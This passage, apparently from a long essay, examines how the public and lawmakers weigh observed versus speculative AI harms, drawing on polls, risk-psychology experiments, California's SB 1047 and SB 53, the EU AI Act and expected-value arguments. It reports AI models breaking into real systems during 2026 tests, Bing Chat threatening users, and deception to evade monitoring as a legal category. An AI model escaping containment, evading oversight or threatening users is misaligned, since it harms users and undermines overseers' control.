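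One reason is that students stopped sampling early, typically after 15 clicks per problem, and 78 per cent saw the rare outcome less often than its true odds implied. All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than expected risked it, but only six of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to later samples. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75 per cent of final choices, compared with 59 per cent for the first half.

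Researchers still dispute how much of this is psychological. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that people simply see too few rare events in small samples, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argued that the effect goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters little for AI takeover, because no one has observed one. Bigger limitations are that "rare" here meant a chance of up to 20 per cent, and that no student could win or lose more than 64 cents on a gamble.

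People usually have both warnings and experience to go on. In later experiments, people repeatedly chose between a certain loss of 1 point and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to take the certain loss at first, but came to prefer the gamble within five rounds of seeing the results. Warnings about AI might similarly have less effect as people use it without disaster. In March 2026, 51 per cent of Americans surveyed by Quinnipiac University (2026) said they used AI for research.

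Elke Weber, one of Hertwig's co-authors, applied these findings to climate change in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006). She argued that people take precautions mainly because they feel worried, and that experiencing harm worries them more than statistics do. Few people had yet noticed serious harm from global warming, so she expected most people to worry too little about it. She also expected the victims of a rare disaster to worry more than its probability justified.

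The students gave rare outcomes too much weight after reading about them, which is hard to reconcile with Weber's view that statistics leave people unmoved. Weber acknowledged that people sometimes ignore small risks altogether, for example by not buying subsidised flood insurance. She conjectured that a hazard's place on Slovic's scales might determine whether people exaggerate or ignore it. The students also had to look at the odds before choosing, whereas people can go for months without thinking about AI takeover, and there are no agreed odds for it.

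Together, these findings suggest that when people know a harm only from description, they take it seriously if someone makes them consider it, think about it little otherwise, and worry less the longer nothing happens. The findings conflict on how strong the first reaction should be. Slovic's account implies that AI takeover is dreadful enough to alarm people, while Weber's implies that it may be too distant and abstract to alarm them.

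### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

Many researchers who study AI's present harms think warnings about extinction distract from those harms. The 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* made this case. It also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to develop one, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* called the focus on "long-term imagined risks" a disservice to people AI already affects.

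One reply, in *Big bang, low bar*, is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be for people to safely ignore it. That is a reason to pay attention to the risk of extinction, but it doesn't show whether doing so draws attention away from other harms.

Weber described some evidence that worrying more about one risk could make people worry less about others. Researchers asked Argentine farmers to rate several worries from 0 to 10, then gave them a forecast of bad weather and asked again. The farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. Psychologists call this a "finite pool of worry". However, some of the drop in political worry may have come from asking the same farmers twice.

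Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the idea on AI in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Two used only American participants, and the other was split equally between the United States and Britain. Participants were randomly assigned to read five news headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI, or to read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

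The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance.

| What people rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
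|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made existential harm seem more possible. In the first study, they also made immediate harm seem more possible, which is the opposite of distraction. Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The simple average across Studies 2 and 3 is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, small enough to be chance.

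People were more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so within ten years, but rated the impact of the two about the same. They considered ethical problems, bias, misinformation and job losses the most pressing. This is the reverse of what Slovic's scales might have led someone to expect, possibly because Hoes and Gilardi asked people what they thought would happen rather than what they dreaded.

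This is good evidence that reading a few stories about extinction does not make people care much less about bias or job losses. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the study as proof that the distraction claim is "simply not true". But critics such as Nature's editors were also talking about who dominates the debate and which rules get written, and the experiments covered neither.

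Hoes and Gilardi's experiments added headlines but never removed any, so they could not show what happens when coverage of one harm replaces coverage of another. If a newspaper replaced three weekly stories about AI bias with three about extinction, its readers might care just as much about bias but would learn less about it. Participants in the experiments could also rate every harm highly, whereas funders and legislatures have to choose how to use limited money and time. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, likewise concludes that the study is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

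In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than those about extinction. They suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in an extinction story, which fits Weber's account of abstract dangers. The team came from organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they measured what raises concern, which may have little to do with which harm is larger.

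### What Americans fear about AI

Roser (2026) compares five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, and in all five, more Americans are negative than positive about AI. In June 2026, 52 per cent told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The ratio of concerned to excited was about two to one in 2021 and is now almost six to one. Roser used only surveys that recruit people at random, because polls that anyone can join may be badly wrong. One such open poll found that 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel and found 3 per cent.

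Many people say they are worried about extinction when a pollster raises it. In September 2026, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Roser took this to mean that 73 per cent believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is probably right if a very small risk counts, but the poll does not show that they think extinction is likely, since a person who puts the chance at 1 per cent could reasonably be concerned.

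When Quinnipiac asked people which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. This partly matches the preference for familiar dangers in the experiments. But human misuse includes both fraud, which happens daily, and engineered pandemics, which have never happened, so the question does not fully separate observed harms from projected ones.

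Other polls show no clear preference for observed harms. In a September AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought protecting workers should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Job losses are also largely a forecast. Young adults are increasingly concerned about AI and worry that it will take jobs (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). People may care more about whether they can imagine a harm happening to them than about how well documented it is.

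Results from the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel, which surveys the public as well as experts, suggest that Americans' pessimism about AI is mostly not about disasters. The public gave a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 little more than half the probability that experts did. Yet in answers collected in April and May 2026, the public was less hopeful about AI than experts were.

| View of AI's effects over the next 20 years | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
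|---|---|---|---|
| Positive overall for the United States | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| People will solve problems better | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| People will form meaningful relationships less well | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

Superforecasters were the most hopeful group and also the most likely to expect a major harmful event. These views are consistent, because a technology could do great good and still cause a disaster that kills 50 people. The public expected slower progress, with a median date of 2037 for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. People who expect weaker AI have less reason to expect AI disasters, so the public's lower estimate of a major harmful event does not necessarily mean that it is less worried about powerful AI.

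The organisers of the 2022 tournament found that the public's estimate of extinction risk changes enormously with the wording of the question, so it is hard to establish whether the public overestimates the risk relative to experts. In the gambling experiments, the students were told the odds, so it was possible to tell whether they exaggerated them.

Concern about AI also hasn't made it a leading political issue. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asks Americans to name the country's biggest problem in their own words. In August and September 2026, about 1 per cent gave an answer that Gallup classed as the advancement of computers or technology. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. These results are compatible because people can easily support a proposal that a pollster reads out even if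 AI wasn't already on their minds or they consider another problem bigger.

### Before and after the 2026 incidents

AI companies began disclosing in July 2026 that their models had broken into real computer systems. If events move people more than arguments do, concern should have risen over the summer. The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked the same question in March and September. In March, before the disclosures, 55 per cent of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53 per cent did.

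The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September sample was about the same size, a real change of 4 points could easily go unnoticed. The question was also about daily life, which the breaches hardly affected. Quinnipiac's question about human survival would be a better test, but a single result from September cannot show a trend.

Some attitudes to AI had worsened before the incidents. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in May 2026, almost back to its 2023 level of 40 per cent. A rise between spring and autumn would therefore not by itself show that the breaches worsened attitudes.

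Comparing different pollsters can produce a false trend. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, while AP-NORC's September figure was 64 per cent. The two organisations recruit people differently (anyone can join YouGov's panel), so the lower figure does not mean that concern fell over the summer. YouGov's own September article was headlined *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

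The lack of a clear jump does not refute Weber, since almost everyone learned about the breaches from the news and few people were harmed by them. Answers to Gallup's open question may show a small change. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of people named technology as the country's biggest problem in each month from May to July, and 1 per cent did in August. Gallup usually interviews about 1,000 people for this question, so the increase could come from fewer than ten people.

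## How policymakers weigh observed and projected harms

Unlike poll respondents, who can say AI worries them without deciding what to do about it, lawmakers have to decide how much evidence justifies a rule, often before much evidence is available.

AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for policymakers the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harms that a rule could have prevented.

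One reason for the delay is that developers know things outsiders do not, such as what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests. Another is that some faults show up only when people use a system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories but scored about as well as other models on standard tests, so a regulator who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

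A company that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, while people outside the company bear much of the harm if something goes wrong. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat these incentives as a separate problem that better evidence alone would not solve. They make no policy recommendations, so they leave open how much evidence policymakers need before acting, a question California answered in two different ways within a year.

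### California's first attempt

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models. Its main requirement, according to the blogger thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, was that a company that spent $100 million on a model write, publish and follow safety protocols. Companies would also have needed the ability to turn off models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would have barred the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, such as mass casualties, even if the model had not yet hurt anyone.

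Some opponents objected that nobody had observed such harms. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes an open letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons resulting from advanced models. It also quotes the investor Martin Casado, who wanted to keep existing rules until people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of earlier computer systems.

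The letter was right about the record. RAND's planning exercise, published that January, had also found that models gave would-be attackers no clear benefit. But the models of 2024 were probably too weak to cause mass casualties, so the absence of casualties was little evidence about the risk from later models, which were the bill's main concern.

Governor Gavin Newsom, in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), rejected the bill on 29 September without adopting the letter's standard. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define this phrase, but such an analysis would presumably still be a projection of where AI will lead, based on measurements of how it is changing.

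Newsom also objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power. It would have applied strict rules to a large model doing basic tasks and ignored a small one used in a dangerous setting. He warned that small, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as large ones. His criticism of the threshold is reasonable, but he was also predicting harm that nobody had observed.

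Wiener replied in a California State Senate press release that leading AI researchers had helped write the bill and that it was absurd to suggest it had no empirical basis. The blogger thezvi found the veto hard to reconcile with Newsom's call for safety protocols, since the bill would have required them. Newsom could, without contradiction, want protocols but dislike the bill's choice of who had to write them. But he began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the message doesn't show how much evidence would have persuaded him to accept costs to that industry.

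### From the veto to a transparency law

Newsom asked a group of experts, including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to help develop the missing analysis, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), argued that evidence should include observed harms as well as computer models, simulations, comparisons with past technologies, and tests in which people try to make a system fail.

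Bommasani and colleagues illustrated this with nuclear weapons, pointing out that nobody needs to see one explode to predict extensive harm. The example supports relying on tested models more than it supports relying on speculation. Physicists could predict an explosion because they had measured how atoms split. Even so, when scientists at Los Alamos bet on the size of the first blast in 1945, their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Nobody has a comparably tested theory of how people might lose control of AI.

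The report divided AI's risks into those with established evidence of harm, such as scams, bias and privacy violations, and those with "unclear but growing" evidence, such as biological attacks and loss of control. For the second group, it mainly recommended rules that would produce more evidence. These included publishing safety information, letting outsiders test models, protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents.

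The evidence had grown since the veto. In February 2025 Anthropic reported a "substantial probability" that its next model would need stricter safeguards against helping people make weapons, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for assisting cyberattacks. These results came from the companies' own tests and concerned only the first steps towards a catastrophe.

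Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. It covers any "foreseeable and material risk" that one of the most powerful models will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. According to AGORA's online copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law applies the idea of marginal risk by excluding harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

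The wording of such a test affects which risks it covers. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the California law with a New York bill, the RAISE Act, under which harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what a developer did. A 2 per cent chance that a model would help someone kill thousands of people could count as foreseeable and material under the California law, but few people would call it probable.

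SB 53 accepts weaker evidence than the New York test, but it also demands less of companies than SB 1047 would have. Large developers must publish their plans for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow them, but the law sets no safety standard for those plans. Legislators weakened it further to satisfy opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.

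They also narrowed the incidents that companies must report. Under the final law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count without an injury if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Anthropic says the four breaches it disclosed in 2026 injured nobody and involved no attempt to evade oversight, so they probably fell outside the definition. Excluding such near misses is a serious flaw in a law meant to generate evidence, because they are the best available warning of a disaster that has never happened.

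### Europe's rules and the 2026 breaches

The European Union's AI Act (2024) regulates "systemic risk" from the most capable general-purpose models. Bengio and colleagues use that term for the effects of widespread AI use, such as job losses, but in the Act it means a risk of large-scale harm. The definition covers "actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society, so it can include harms that have not yet occurred. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that companies should assess, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

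The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The table compares the evidence that each side in California and the EU asked for with the action at stake.

| Document | Standard of evidence | Action at stake |
|---|---|---|
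| SB 1047 | "Unreasonable risk" of critical harm | Safety protocols, a shutdown ability and a ban on unsafe releases |
| Lofgren's letter | Scientific evidence of harm | The same bill |
| Newsom's veto | Measured trends in what AI can do | The same bill |
| California report | Observed harms, history, modelling and tests | Disclosure, outside testing and incident reports |
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | Published safety plans and incident reports |
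| EU AI Act | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" effects | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU's rules on AI models on 2 August 2026, just after AI companies first disclosed that their models had broken into real systems. It can inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). By mid-October it had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

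Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, as The Next Web noted in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Act exempts some pre-market research and testing, and the models broke out during tests. The Commission could have acted on foreseeable harm alone, but its first known move against these companies followed an observed harm. Its powers were so new that this is weak evidence about whether it would otherwise have waited.

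### Can a demand for evidence prevent its collection?

Casper and colleagues argue that governments that insist on evidence before acting can make that evidence harder to get. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it. If no rule requires companies to disclose the causes of such problems, researchers cannot study them, and opponents of regulation can point to the lack of research.

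The evidence is also skewed towards harms that are easy to measure. Developers can easily detect openly hateful statements about a group and train models not to make them, but subtler biases remain in the words that models associate with different groups. A strict standard of evidence can therefore lead governments to neglect present harms as well as future ones.

Casper and colleagues also think that industries use calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They print part of Lofgren's letter next to a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. They propose 15 goals to help governments identify and study AI risks. They found that the United States, China, the EU and four other countries all had substantial room to adopt more such policies.

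The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks. The doctor was asking for more evidence after the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas evidence that AI could cause mass casualties was thin in 2024. People also remember cases where delay was disastrous better than cases where it would have helped, such as the American swine flu vaccination programme of 1976.

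Many people who ask for evidence also accept the kind of rule that Casper and colleagues want. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, whose 2024 article is one of Casper and colleagues' main targets, asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Bommasani then became a lead writer of the California report, which recommended disclosure and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the article's authors had industry ties it did not disclose. Undisclosed ties are a good reason to check the article's reasoning carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

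The two sides may still disagree about burdensome measures, such as banning a model or requiring a licence to train one. A lack of evidence cannot justify such measures. It also cannot justify investigating every imaginable harm, so even a rule that only gathers information needs some positive reason to think the harm is plausible.

### Do speculative scenarios crowd out present harms?

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, takes nearly the opposite view. In the group's *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but think superintelligence scenarios draw attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. They note that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, and that a fellowship it funded placed an adviser with Martin Heinrich, one of four senators later chosen to lead the US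 Senate's work on AI.

Their best argument is that if someone multiplies even a tiny chance of extinction by the value of every life that might exist in the future, the result will exceed any benefit to people alive now. This remains true even if new evidence makes the chance a thousand times smaller, so evidence has almost no effect on the conclusion. Loi and colleagues add that the numbers look neutral but leave out whatever is hard to count, such as dignity and rights.

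The case for taking AI catastrophe seriously does not depend on counting future generations. A 1 per cent risk of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If evidence lowered the estimated risk a thousandfold, that figure would fall to 80,000, and a government could then reasonably put other problems first.

Supporting the claim about diverted money would require evidence of where the $336 million would otherwise have gone. California's record offers a small test of the claim about lawmakers' attention. In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" from AI. The long debate over catastrophe evidently did not stop the state from legislating on present harms, although the state might have passed even more such laws without that debate.

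Loi and colleagues also suspect that companies like to discuss distant risks because it does not threaten their profits. That may be true of discussion, but much of Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047, which would have created legal duties to address such risks. Their argument that rights violations could erode democracy until societies can no longer cope with existential threats also relies on a speculative chain of events. It may be a good argument, but by their own standards it needs the same scrutiny as a story about superintelligence.

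### Science as a slow court

Cotra is very worried about AI catastrophe but largely defends strict standards of evidence. She compares science to a court, which throws out rumours even when they would help a reasonable person guess who committed a crime. Such rules make science slow, but they let people with very different prior beliefs agree on a set of facts. Cotra was therefore more sympathetic to Narayanan and Kapoor's case against basing policy on extinction estimates than most people who share her worries are. She expects that if governments relaxed the link between policy and science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules.

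She also thinks these norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI is changing faster than scientists can study it. She hopes faster AI progress will also produce evidence faster, so that scientists can agree on enough to support serious technical standards in time. She gives no probability for this, and a commenter on her essay asked for one.

The comparison with courts can also support acting earlier. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but a judge can approve a search on much weaker evidence, partly because a search harms the suspect less than prison and may turn up better evidence. In the same way, a government could order an inspection of an AI company on evidence that would not justify shutting it down.

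Governments can also decide who has to supply the proof. Drug companies must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before they sell it, and few people consider this unscientific. Applying the same rule to AI would be much harder, because drug regulators know roughly what harms to look for and have trials that can detect them. An AI developer might be unable to prove that its model could never cause a catastrophe, even if the model were safe.

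### What voters reward and what officials avoid

Officials may neglect unobserved harms even when the evidence is good, because preventing a disaster wins few votes. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US election results with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage.

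The study could not assign spending to places at random, and many voters may not have known about the preparedness money. But voters can remember the last flood or storm. If politicians get little credit for preparing for the next one, they can probably expect even less for preventing an AI catastrophe that nobody has seen. The 86 per cent of Americans who told Quinnipiac that they supported safety standards for AI companies may not vote on that issue.

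Officials' attitudes to uncertainty could also matter. Suppose a person wins a prize for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two bags. One bag holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Many people prefer the first bag, though they have no reason to expect worse luck with the second. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion. Loïc Berger and Valentina Bosetti tested policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference for *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* (2020), and found that they generally preferred known odds too. Mistakes in combining probabilities did not fully explain the preference.

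An aversion to unknown odds could lead officials either to regulate speculative risks or to leave them alone, because a new law also has unknown effects. An official who finds unregulated AI more uncertain will want rules, while one who finds the rules more uncertain will want to leave things as they are. In his veto message, Newsom worried about both a catastrophe and curtailing innovation. The experiment cannot predict which worry will prevail, and how someone chooses between small bets may be a poor guide to how they govern.

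### Pricing attacks that have never happened

The US government already requires insurers to quantify unprecedented harm. Under federal terrorism insurance rules, the Treasury sends them detailed accounts of imaginary attacks and asks what each would cost them. For a fictional car bomb in Atlanta, insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and workers' medical claims within about 10 kilometres of the blast.

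Carpenter and colleagues propose a similar exercise for AI, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) calls on the federal government to run it for the most severe AI risks. The proposed exercise would assess how likely a loss is as well as how large it would be, whereas the Treasury mainly considers its size.

In their process, an agency, which could be a public body, a charity or an insurer, writes a detailed story about a catastrophe. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it through subway cars that 5,000 people then ride. The agency sends the story to a separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price insurance. They estimate how likely the event is in a given period and how much it would cost, and they also update their estimates for harms that have already occurred. The agency combines these figures, publishes them with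 the story, and starts again with a new story.

Suppose, with invented figures, that underwriters give one scenario a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $40 billion, and another a 1 in 1,000 chance and a cost of $300 billion. The expected annual loss is:

$40 billion ÷ 200 + $300 billion ÷ 1,000 = $500 million

An analyst who counted only past events would estimate the expected cost of an unprecedented event at zero. Carpenter and colleagues allow for an analyst who does no formal speculation but still notices a fraction, π, of the imagined risk. If λ is the yearly rate of an event and ξ is its average cost, that analyst underestimates the expected yearly cost by (1 − π)λξ. For example, if λξ is $500 million and π is 0.3, the estimate is $350 million too low.

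The scenarios can also help people prevent the events they describe. If laboratory inspections halved the chance of the first scenario, they would save an expected $100 million a year, which a government could compare with their cost.

The weakest part of the proposal is that nobody can check the underwriters' estimate, which the formula uses to measure the shortfall. If they put the expected loss at $500 million and the true figure were $50 million, their estimate would be $450 million too high. An analyst who noticed only 30 per cent of the imagined risk would say $150 million, which is $100 million too high. Carpenter and colleagues include errors in their model but assume that these average out to zero. Nobody can test that assumption without a real catastrophe to compare with, and repeating the cycle will not remove a bias that all the underwriters share.

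Keeping writers and underwriters apart should help, because an underwriter can read a terrifying story and still call it nearly impossible. But if the underwriters are frightened too, a single scenario could push the estimated risk past the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. In the model, this is more likely in early rounds, when few other estimates balance it.

Adding up scenarios also counts some losses twice if the stories describe overlapping events. The model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack might inspire others, and damage to a power grid could spread to banks and transport. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories and miss the event that matters. Publishing the scenarios could give attackers ideas, and Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a misaligned AI system might choose a method nobody had written about. They would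 therefore keep some scenarios secret, but outsiders could not then criticise those estimates.

AI-assisted cyberattacks would be a sensible place to start, because insurers can check their figures against existing claims from ordinary cyberattacks. They would have no such claims for an AI takeover, and no one could file a claim after a takeover that killed everyone.

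## How to set priorities when the evidence is unequal

Suppose a charity can fund either malaria nets or an AI safety project. Its staff estimate from good trials that nets save 15 lives per $100,000. The standard deviation of their error is 2, so they expect to be within 2 lives of the truth about two-thirds of the time. They estimate that the AI project would save 40 lives per $100,000, but with a standard deviation of 20, because they had to guess how likely a catastrophe is and how much the research would help. These figures are invented, but funders and governments face similar choices. They could use at least four decision rules, which do not always lead to the same result.

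### Taking the estimates at face value

The simplest rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the staff treat their estimates as expected values, the AI project ranks higher, at 40 to 15, however weak the evidence for its estimate.

Under this rule, the result can depend on one disputed number. Suppose that $10 billion of safety work would cut the risk of extinction from AI this century by a hundredth of its current size. If the risk is 10 per cent, Ord's figure for existential catastrophe, the work would save an expected 8 million of the people alive today, at $1,250 each. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' median, saving each life would cost about $33,000. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes an estimate by the charity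 evaluator GiveWell that bed nets save a life for around $5,000. The AI work would therefore save lives for less money than nets on Ord's figure, but not on the superforecasters'.

Many people who want to reduce existential risk count everyone who might live in the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that Earth could support another 10^16 lives over the next billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 100 million lives. Under the same approach, reducing well-understood risks also has huge value. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per life saved.

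Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future people count equally, but thinks such estimates are far too high. Bostrom's tiny reduction applies to the total risk over 10 million centuries, and people today can hardly influence most of that risk. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to average less than about two in a million per century. That is roughly 100,000 times lower than many estimates of the risk this century.

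Thorstad also objects that these calculations ignore other ways in which humanity could die out. One widely cited analysis considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by a hundredth of its size. On its highest estimate, that risk was 2 per cent per century, so the spending would reduce it by 0.02 percentage points. The analysis assumed that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, which makes 10^16 years of life. The expected benefit was:

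0.0002 × 10^16 = 2 trillion years of life, at 12.5 cents each

Now suppose that the total risk of extinction from all causes is 20 per cent per century. Humanity can then expect to last only about five centuries, or 5 trillion years of life. If the spending lowers the biological risk only in the present century, the expected benefit is:

0.0002 × 5 trillion = 1 billion years of life, at $250 each

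Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health programmes is a cost of about $100 per year of life, so on these assumptions those programmes are the better choice. Removing a single danger is worth less the more dangerous someone thinks the future is. The main exception is when risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there, because surviving this century would then secure a long future. Thorstad adds that these estimates ignore population change, even though standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall well below one billion.

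These are strong objections to the largest numbers, but they do not affect the comparison based on people alive today. The main problem with that comparison is that nobody knows whether 10 per cent or 0.38 per cent is closer to the truth.

### Discounting estimates that could be badly wrong

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who always choose the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if they are as likely to estimate too low as too high. An option often comes first partly because someone overestimated it. If three options are all worth zero and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it will be about 2, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

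The optimiser's curse also biases choices towards the options people know least about. A commenter on that post imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate of its contents on the lid. One estimate was 50, with an error of at most one coin. The other nine estimates ranged from 36 to 60 and had much larger errors. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so anyone who chose the box marked 60 got fewer coins than the box marked 50 contained.

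In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some of their simulated figures but still found that the disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart. If AI is a far bigger problem than any other, someone who ranks it first is therefore less likely to have been misled by the curse.

Smith and Winkler's solution is to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing them. GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky applied the same idea to charity in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He pointed out that most people would trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. A beer-ranking website makes this adjustment by giving each beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average, which was 3.66 at the time. Under that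 formula, the restaurant with three reviews would score 3.97 and the one with 200 would score 4.70.

Charities have no count of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. Suppose that the charity's staff think projects of this general kind save 10 lives per $100,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and that both this prior and their errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. They should move from the prior towards each estimate by a fraction equal to the prior's variance (its standard deviation squared) divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the error's. For nets, this gives:

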